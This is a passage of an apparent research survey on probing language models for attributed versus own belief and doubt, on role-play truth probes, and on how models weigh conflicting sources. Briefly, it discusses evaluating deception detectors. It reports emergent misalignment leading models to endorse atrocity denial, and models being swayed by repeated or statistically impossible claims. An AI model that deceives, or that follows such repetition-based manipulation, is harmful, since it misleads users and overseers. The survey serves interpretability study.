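We can separate the explanations by combining four descriptions of Anna's attitude with a true claim and a false one. The three middle columns show which sentences should score high under each explanation. The last column shows an imaginary probe's scores.

| Sentence | Anna's doubt | The model's doubt | The word "doubts" | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
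| Anna doubts that Paris is in France | High | Low | High | 7 |
| Anna never doubts that Paris is in France | Low | Low | High | 5 |
| Anna never believes that Paris is in France | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Anna believes that Paris is in France | Low | Low | Low | 1 |
| Anna doubts that Paris is in Italy | High | High | High | 8 |
| Anna never doubts that Paris is in Italy | Low | High | High | 6 |
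| Anna never believes that Paris is in Italy | High | High | Low | 4 |
| Anna believes that Paris is in Italy | Low | High | Low | 2 |

Any two of the three properties are both present or both absent in exactly four of the eight sentences, so a probe that detects only one of them has an AUROC of 0.5 for the other two. Real probes may respond to several properties at once, and comparing average scores shows how much each contributes. In the example, sentences with "doubts" average 6.5 and the others 2.5, a difference of 4. The same calculation gives 2 for Anna's doubt and 1 for the model's, so this probe mostly detects the word.

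"Never" and "believes" occur equally often whether or not Anna doubts the claim, so neither word alone indicates her attitude. "Italy", however, occurs only in the false claims. Adding "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" corrects this imbalance.

A probe could also detect doubt without distinguishing who has it. Swapping the names in "Anna doubts and Ben believes that Paris is in France" changes who doubts but keeps the same words. A probe for Anna's doubt should score the original sentence higher, while a probe that only detects that somebody doubts should score both versions about the same.

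The claims should be well covered in the model's training data. If Anna doubts that a certain clinic is open on Sundays, her doubt may be the only information the model has about the clinic, so the model's own estimate of the probability that it is open could reasonably fall too. The two kinds of doubt would then rise together even if the model represents them separately.

### How models track what a character believes

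A probe can detect Anna's attitude only if the model represents it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention component, used to read what a story's protagonist believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. Many heads outside the earliest layers carried readable information about the observer's belief, and probes on heads in the middle layers were the most accurate. Most heads carried no readable information about the protagonist's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time. These accuracies show that the information was present, but not how the model computed it.

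Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". Asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story mentions that she can see what Bob does. The model finds the answer by what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks, in which attention uses a stored reference to retrieve information from an earlier token:

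1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. It copies the marks for the character and object to the token for the matching drink. The activation at "coffee" now contains "second character, second object" as well as "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink" (the binding lookback).
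4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the token again and retrieve the word "coffee" (the answer lookback).

A model that reads from left to right processes the text before it reaches the question, so storing references with the information they lead to can prepare it for many possible questions.

The best evidence for the last step comes from an interchange experiment. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story, in which Carla and her cup came first and the cup contained tea. They copied the activation at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. From layer 56 onwards, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the activation already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activation must therefore have contained a reference to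 the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story.

A third lookback handles what characters can see. Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character could not see the other and copied in activations from versions in which she could. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying those of the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were copied. We would expect this if those layers match a reference in one place with a copy of it in the other, since changing only one would break the match.

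This evidence is unusually detailed, but it comes from an easy task. The prompt explained how characters form beliefs and when to answer "unknown", and the interventions used only stories that the model had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 31% of the stories with visibility information correctly, compared with 92% for the larger model, so smaller models may not use the same steps. Characters in these stories have either a correct belief or no belief, so the model never has to distinguish a false belief from the truth. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, an existing dataset with more complex stories.

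### One slot for the value, separate routes to it

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied cases where a person's belief conflicts with reality. Their texts state, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue and that in reality it is red. The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The order of the two statements varied at random, so a model could not score well by repeating the last colour.

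Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions, a subspace, that controls the answer. They replaced only the part of the activation in this subspace with its value from a matched prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to the other prompt's colour. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a subspace fitted to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect it had on the belief question. The models apparently store the colour in the same form whether it is Anna's belief or a fact. Steele and colleagues call this subspace the value slot.

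The activation at the end of the question distinguishes belief from reality. To find where, Steele and colleagues took a separate text about another object in another colour, such as one in which Ben believes that a box is green, and copied part of its activation into the last token of "The cup is". The models usually complete this phrase with the real colour, red. The answer should change to "green" if the copied part contained a colour, or to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it contained the information that the question is about a belief. The models gave the cup's believed colour every time. A different subspace of the activation switched answers from belief to reality. In the main comparison, using either subspace to make the opposite switch had at most 16% of the normal effect. The researchers call these subspaces routers because they select which of the stored values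 the model retrieves.

They also removed the routers from runs without any other intervention. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore probably uses the routers in normal operation, rather than being affected by them only when they are manipulated.

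The lookback account describes one of two ways to fill the slot. A text can state what Anna believes, or the model can infer it from what she saw. In models without instruction tuning, a subspace fitted to one kind of belief controlled the other with 74% to 97% of its usual effect. Only inferred beliefs depended on visibility. Changing which painter Anna could see changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases, whereas adding a clause about visibility to a stated belief never changed the answer.

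In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour token perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones at layers 1 to 28, but the value slot at that token does not make this distinction. The probe may have detected little more than the words "believes" or "in reality", which attention can bring in from earlier in the clause by layer 1. A study of Anna's doubt should therefore also probe the end of a question about Anna, where the model selects whose view to report.

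The evidence comes from a few short templates. Models without instruction tuning needed worked examples in the prompt to answer the questions reliably. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the study's accuracy requirement on only one of five samples of stimuli, while the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five. In one control on the Qwen models, copying in the "belief" signal when the question was already about a belief disrupted some answers, though it should have changed nothing.

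A model can also have the representations it needs but not use them unless the prompt guides it. When a question asked what one person thinks another person thinks, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. With a prompt that walked through the two steps, the base version reached 100%. If a model gives the wrong answer about what Ben thinks of Anna's doubt, researchers should try such a prompt before concluding that the model doesn't represent the doubt.

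It is less clear how much of this applies to doubt. "Anna believes the cup is blue" gives the model a colour to store, but "Anna doubts the cup is blue" leaves open which colour she expects. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router fitted to "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", but all three commit Anna to a colour. A good next experiment would be to ask the model "Does Anna think the cup is blue?" and test whether the same router selects her attitude when the text contains "doubts".

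### Truth probes during role-play

"Reality" in these stories is whatever the text asserts, because the model has no other information about Anna's cup. Role-play shows what happens when a character's view conflicts with the model's knowledge of the world. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as scientists of his time did.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares two kinds of claims that are false today. A historical persona would have believed the "era-believed" claims and rejected the "era-false" ones, which are about the same topics. If a probe responds only to the instruction to play a character, as some of the lie detectors described above did, its scores for both kinds should shift equally. The main study covers 15 personas (ten historical figures and five general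 types from a period), with 120 claims of each kind per persona.

The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They put the claims in the user's message and probed the last token, so the model was reading the claims in character instead of making them. Putting the claims in the model's own turn did not significantly change the results.

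They induced the personas in several ways, including prompts, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

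| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about claims that people of a given era believed. In the last row, the shift applies to claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, while the behavioural results cover a wider range of false claims.

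Simple fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than what the probe measured. The model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time. But when the researchers presented a claim believed in the persona's era as the model's own statement and then objected that many experts disagree, the model usually backed down, often while staying in character. When the claim was both true and accepted in that era, the model defended it 64.9% of the time.

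Role-play, whether by prompting or fine-tuning, still raised scores for era-believed claims relative to era-false claims for all 15 personas. So the truth probe picked up some of the persona's attitude, even though it was trained only to separate true from false. After fine-tuning, era-believed claims scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that the persona would have accepted and that are still true. Fine-tuning had raised the era-believed claims by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. Ordinary falsehoods average 0, so the probe probably responds to how plausible a claim sounds as well as to whether the model treats it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood.

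The probe score correlated weakly (0.21) with whether models defended their claims, and the correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. Models defended claims about 7% of the time when the score was one standard deviation below the persona's average, and 27% when it was one above.

The figure for Open Character Training is less certain than the others. The paper gives 0.124 both as the shift of era-believed claims and as the difference between the shifts of the two kinds of false claim at layer 30, so it may not be directly comparable with the 0.05 from simple fine-tuning. The choice of layer also mattered for the original probe, which was trained on plain sentences. On Llama, it performed at chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. A researcher using layer 28 could have mistaken the probe's failure for a change in the model's beliefs.

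### Doubt in the first person

"It is raining, but Anna doesn't believe it" is an ordinary sentence. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, even though it could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this paradox in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied. To notice the problem, a reader has to attribute both the implied belief and the stated lack of belief to the same person.

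In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences, each attributed to a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models judged that these sentences made less sense than coherent ones ("…, but that's okay") and more sense than contradictions ("…, but it isn't"), as people do. Rewording the second half did not generally make the sentences more acceptable, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

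The models' judgments also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which makes sense because reading something aloud doesn't commit her to it. This context raised acceptance of what she said by 53 percentage points for models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 points for those with it off. Acceptance of coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

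Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by working out what Robin must believe. A listener who does this can use Bayes' rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in a particular situation, the last factor is 0, and the listener should rule that situation out. The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations. They separately asked how likely each situation was, given what she said.

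The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models expected her to say that it isn't safe and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given this second sentence, they often accepted the same situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they should have excluded, depending on the model family, which was more than with reasoning off.

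Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about Moore's paradox instead of reasoning about the speaker. In some model families, Moore's name appears in the written reasoning more than 89% of the time. That makes recall plausible, but they point out that written reasoning need not reflect how a model reaches its answer. People's judgements as speakers and as listeners may not match perfectly either. For probing, it is safer to conclude that a model's correct verdict on a Moorean sentence does not show that it has represented Robin's beliefs.

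First-person wording in a model's own answers is also a poor guide to stance. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, asked eight models the same 104 questions in five ways. One version asks what experts generally hold, and another asks for the model's personal position. Despite the name, this is a test of behaviour and does not probe activations. One of their measures counts phrases:

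attribution rate = self-attributions / (self-attributions + attributions to others)

Self-attributions include "I think" and "in my view", and attributions to others include "research shows" and "experts argue". Another measure uses two language models to label each sentence of the answer:

stance density = sentences with the model's own stance / (those sentences + sentences that report facts or others' views)

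In the answer "I think most economists support the tax. I think the main reason is its low cost to collect," both attributions are to the model itself, so the attribution rate is 1. But the stance density is 0 if the judges decide that both sentences report facts or other people's views.

Liu and Ren found that the use of phrases such as "I think" can vary a lot between versions of a question without a corresponding change in the stance expressed, and that stance density gave the clearest signal. In one example, GLM-5's stance density was 0.375 for the neutral question, 0.400 when the question asked for its personal position and 0.600 when it invited disagreement. The measure excludes sentences on which the two judges disagree, and there are no human labels to check the rest. The prompt for a personal position also addresses the model "as an agent with your own views", which may lead it to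 play a role. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model expresses a stance on request, and we can't infer from it that the model's own judgement has changed.

### Whether models have beliefs of their own

The text supplies the correct label for Anna's doubt, but not for the model's own. Researchers who train a probe on the model's doubt usually label each claim by whether it is true instead, assuming that the model knows this. Probes that sort claims into true, false and neither rely on the same substitution. Whether they measure the model's beliefs depends on what we count as a belief.

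*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* offers one way to identify a model's own beliefs, using four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Accuracy matters on topics where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires, for example, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They report that large models distinguish well between true and false claims and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and the results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal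 functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

This is a reasonable conclusion if a belief is a state with the right causes and effects. The evidence for uniformity is the hardest to interpret, because a probe trained on several subjects can succeed even if those subjects share no direction for truth, as in the two-topic example above. The moderate coherence also matters, because if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.5, it isn't obvious whether we should call its degree of belief in the claim 0.8 or 0.5.

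Another objection is that a model's apparent beliefs change too easily with the context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem for lie detection. A model may assert something in one conversation and honestly deny it in another because the second prompt changed what it treats as true. A researcher could then mislabel the denial as a lie. Role-play makes labelling harder still, because a model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. Labels for doubt have the same problem, since a model that calls a claim doubtful after a sceptical prompt may have become less confident or may just be matching the prompt's tone.

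In the role-play study, prompts changed what the models said far more than they changed the truth probe's scores, so some contexts seem to leave the model's judgement mostly intact. But we can't assume this of every context, because Dies and colleagues found that models withdrew many correct judgements after reading a list of invented or fictional statements.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a more general reply. They ask whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deduction, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each of 500 cases per domain, the models answered 16 questions, which included estimates of a probability,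 decisions, and bets at given odds. For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where z is the degree of belief, logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z), and α and β describe how the decision depends on it. With α = 0 and β = 2, a belief of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of "yes". A belief of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which the formula squares to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance.

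To test the idea, they estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

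Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while and then measured its beliefs separately in several continuations from the same point. The beliefs changed considerably as the reasoning went on. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it can be useful to attribute beliefs to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model itself. On this view, beliefs that change between conversations are no more a sign of incoherence than two people disagreeing, as long as the answers within each conversation fit together.

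This rebuts the claim that models have no stable beliefs, but it does not show that they keep their beliefs for good reasons. A model that abandons a well-known fact because a user sounds annoyed could still give coherent answers afterwards. The 16 answers might also agree only because they all depend on the same patient's age and test results. A fixed formula with those inputs would pass the test too, which is a problem only for people who think that a belief requires more than predictable behaviour.

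A researcher comparing a speaker's doubt with the model's own should measure both in the same context. For example, after the sentence "Anna doubts that Paris is in France", the researcher can ask the model several differently worded questions about where Paris is, including one framed as a bet. If the model answers as confidently as it does without the sentence, but a probe for doubt still gives a high score, the probe is probably not measuring the model's own doubt.

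## Measuring how a model weighs its sources

Trust in a source and judgement of a claim are usually correlated, since reliable sources mostly make plausible claims. To separate them, a researcher can keep the claim fixed and change who makes it, or keep the speaker fixed and change the evidence behind the claim. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses prompts in which one sentence gives a source's record (independent checks found its earlier reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time) and another gives its estimate of the probability of the next outcome, such as 0.75. A model with no other information could reasonably answer 0.75 in both cases, but new observations should change its answer more when the estimate came from the less reliable source.

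For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give each source. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and a source gives the right one with probability r. The odds on its answer are then r/(1 − r), which is 19 to 1 for r = 0.95 and 1.22 to 1 for r = 0.55. If the better source gives A and the weaker one gives B, the odds on A are 19/1.22, or about 15.5 to 1. B becomes more likely than A only if at least fifteen independent sources of the weaker kind give it, and a source that repeats itself should still count only once.

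### Which sources win when facts conflict

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on conflicts of this kind. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity, such as a person, building or product. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. It could not rely on prior knowledge, because the entities were fictional and both versions were plausible. The sources were also fictional, and included government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

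Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the study showed every pair in both orders. It also compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without sources:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 without sources and 0.72 when answer A comes from a ministry and answer B from a newspaper, its preference for the ministry over the newspaper is 12 percentage points.

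All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

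When asked which source is more credible, models state preferences that differ somewhat from the ones they act on. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was stronger. In 38, a significant preference reversed. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked. Models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their actual ones, so a survey of stated preferences would overestimate how uniformly models behave.

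These experiments forced models to choose between two facts. When given a third option, "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the two facts in most cases, though nothing in the tables showed which was correct. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### Repetition and majorities

The ranking did not survive repetition. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts and gave the accounts an advantage in three different ways:

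| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third cases, all models switched to the social media version. A careful reader would treat the first two cases alike, because two accounts agree in both, and would ignore the repetition in the third. The models responded mainly to the number of tables. The 6.2 points may underestimate the effect of a true majority, since a second name in a header is easy to overlook, but this cannot explain why a repeated table from a single account mattered so much.

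The original preference was also small in some models. Gemma-3-4B favoured the government over social media by 3.4 points, while repetition shifted its preference by 33.2 points. A ranking can therefore have little influence on any particular answer even if it is nearly the same in every model.

Telling models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points, even though it had used only newspapers and people as sources. It is unknown whether the method would work on ordinary documents, which repeat a claim in different words. The study used tables and English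 text, without step-by-step reasoning.

### Four sources and an impossible statistic

In these tables, the only reason to prefer one version was its source. Real sources also give reasons for their claims, and a reader can check some of those reasons. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check them when sources disagree. Each prompt is a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity and someone asks the model for its best estimate. One source is an analyst, and only the analyst's message varies between versions of a chat. The chats cover venture capital (how many customers a company retains), marketing (the return on advertising) and public health (how common an infection is).

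The analyst's message takes six forms. In the venture capital chats, they are:

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that it comes from "my churn model" |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
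| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that do not fit the task |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, with a measure of fit |

The study the analyst describes could not have produced the impossible statistics. One example reports a 95% interval only 0.06 percentage points wide for 75% retention among 2,400 accounts. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) = 0.0088, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the reported one would need about 8 million accounts. The marketing example reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. The public health example reports a correlation of 0.97 between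 measurements so noisy that the highest possible correlation is about 0.75.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources. A value of 0 means that the model follows the others, and 1 that it adopts the analyst's figure. Suppose the others average 82%, the analyst reports 49% and the model answers 53%:

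SPI = (53 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −29 / −33 = 0.88

A plain average of all four sources would be 73.75%, which gives an SPI of 0.25, so the model in this example gives the analyst far more than an equal share of the weight. The numbers are similar to those in a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval looked unrealistically precise, then settled on 52–55%.

The index is only comparable between chats where the same number of sources agree with the analyst. If another source also gives a low figure, c moves towards a and the denominator shrinks.

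### What the models did with the flaws

The study covered Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. When nobody agreed with the analyst, adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the SPI by 0.445 on average. Adding unsuitable methods raised it very little.

Impossible statistics had about 74% of the pull of valid ones. This figure refers only to what the statistics add to the description of the method:

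share recovered = (SPI with impossible statistics − SPI without statistics) / (SPI with valid statistics − SPI without statistics)

If the SPI were 0.40 without statistics and 0.50 with valid ones, a figure of 74% would mean that impossible statistics raised it to 0.474, or 74% of the increase from valid ones. For a reader who checks the numbers, the figure should be 0% or less, because an impossible statistic is a reason to doubt the rest of the message.

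Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them only the analyst's message and asking for a statistical review. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the study counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. In venture capital, the models identified it in at least 95% of cases. In public health, five models did so in 75% to 97% of cases and GPT-5.4 in only 20%. In marketing, the rates were between 0% and 23%, so a model that accepts the impossible p-value in a chat may be failing to detect the error.

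The 74% also combines quite different results from the three domains. Another measure in the study is the analyst's share of the total influence of the four sources, for which equal weighting gives 25%:

| Model | Venture capital: no statistics | valid | impossible | Public health: no statistics | valid | impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
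| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |

In venture capital, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave a source that cited the impossible interval almost exactly as much weight as one that cited no statistics, and the other three models partly discounted the interval. These shares average over chats with different amounts of agreement, so they are less well controlled than the SPI, but they don't fit the claim that models ignore whether statistics are valid. The public health results support that claim much better. There, five of the models could usually explain what was wrong with the correlation of 0.97, yet they gave the analyst more weight for citing it than for citing a valid one.

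The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29.4% of the venture capital chats, more than any other model, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those chats. In public health, no model questioned the correlation in more than 6.3% of chats. These figures exclude GPT-5.4 because OpenAI does not release its reasoning. A language model identified which chats contained questioning, and its labels matched a human reader's only moderately well.

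Disclosing a conflict of interest shifted the SPI by only 0.018, and presenting one source as senior had no measurable effect. These results are compatible with the ranking Schuster and colleagues found, because the sources in that study gave no reasons that could compete with their identity. The conflict disclosures were also indirect. One reads "Same model I built when I sourced them", which a language model could easily take as a sign of experience.

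### Asking models to check the numbers

The review prompt asked for flaws, while the chat prompt asked for an estimate, so the two conditions differ in more than the number of sources. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the chats. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. A second prompt asked the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. A third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as intervals too narrow for the sample. These are the SPIs with and without the checklist:

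| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces general scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Opus and Sonnet fit this description best, probably because asking them to look for flaws leads them to criticise sound claims too, as it did in the reviews.

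But the checklist also widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. The gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4 with almost no loss of trust in valid statistics. That loss was large in some models and small in others. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, since the person writing it has to know the flaws in advance.

### Probes for method and for numeric validity

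Pradhan and Goley then looked for both properties in the activations of the two open-weight models, Qwen and OLMo, using difference-of-means probes on the last token of the prompt. The methodology probe separates sound methods from unsuitable ones when both descriptions include statistics. The numeric probe separates valid statistics from impossible ones that follow the same description. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another, because a probe that works in a new domain cannot have relied on the wording of the first.

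At layer 8 of 64, the methodology probe had an average AUROC of 0.83 on new domains in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while the numeric probe was close to chance at 0.52 and 0.56. The methodology scores are somewhat inflated because that probe transferred best at layer 8, but the numeric probe stayed near chance at every layer. Another probe, trained to detect whether the message contained statistics, also transferred in both models. The activations therefore contain a signal common to the three domains for whether the analyst reports statistics, but not for whether those statistics are possible.

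When the models saw the analyst's message alone, numeric validity appeared to be readable. The study reports an average separability of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where separability is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. This measure gives full marks to a probe that gets everything backwards. These are the AUROCs themselves:

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
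| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Marketing | Venture capital | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Marketing | Public health | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Their averages are 0.40 and 0.46, so by the standard applied to the methodology probe, numeric validity did not transfer in isolation either. Venture capital and marketing share a direction, which is reversed in public health. Pradhan and Goley attribute this to the type of flaw, which is excessive precision in the first two domains and an excessive correlation in the third. A simpler explanation is that the flaws in the first two domains add long strings of digits, such as 0.00003, which a probe could detect without representing validity.

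Each domain also has only four different messages, two with valid statistics and two with impossible ones, apart from an optional remark about the analyst's interests. If a direction ranks four such messages at random, the six possible outcomes have AUROCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average separability is then 0.75, so a value of 0.88 is much less impressive than it looks. All the AUROCs for OLMo are multiples of 0.25, as we would expect if it treated each class as two distinct items.

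In the chats, average separability fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Pradhan and Goley conclude that synthesising several sources suppresses the signal. However, a probe trained and tested on the venture capital chats still had an AUROC of 0.995 in OLMo. The impossible interval was therefore still detectable at the last token of the chat, though the probe might again have been detecting the format of the digits. The chats lack a signal that works across domains, but the isolated messages provide little evidence of one either.

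According to the study, a nonlinear signal could have gone undetected. A small neural network probe did no better than the linear probe on numeric validity (0.53 for Qwen and about the same for OLMo). But it also transferred worse on methodology (0.67 versus 0.83 in Qwen), so it was probably fitting details of the training domain and might have missed a weak general signal.

### Tracing the effect of the analyst's wording

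Causal tracing tests whether particular tokens affect the answer. Pradhan and Goley ran Qwen on a chat, ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the analyst's presentation, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activations at one layer and one set of positions. They made the model answer immediately, without reasoning, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

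ρ = (E_restored − E_noisy) / (E_original − E_noisy)

E is the expected first digit of the estimate. If E is 5.0 in the original run, 7.5 with noise and 5.5 after restoring an activation, then ρ = (5.5 − 7.5)/(5.0 − 7.5) = 0.8. The first digit is a crude measure for some of the chats, because the analyst's high estimate in public health is 10.5%, which begins with a 1.

Restoring the presentation tokens in the lower layers recovered much of the answer. From roughly layer 50, restoring the last position worked better, so the information had moved there by then. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. A second analysis measured how much each component directly raises or lowers the analyst's figure. It found a push against the figure when the method was unsuitable, but none when the statistics were impossible.

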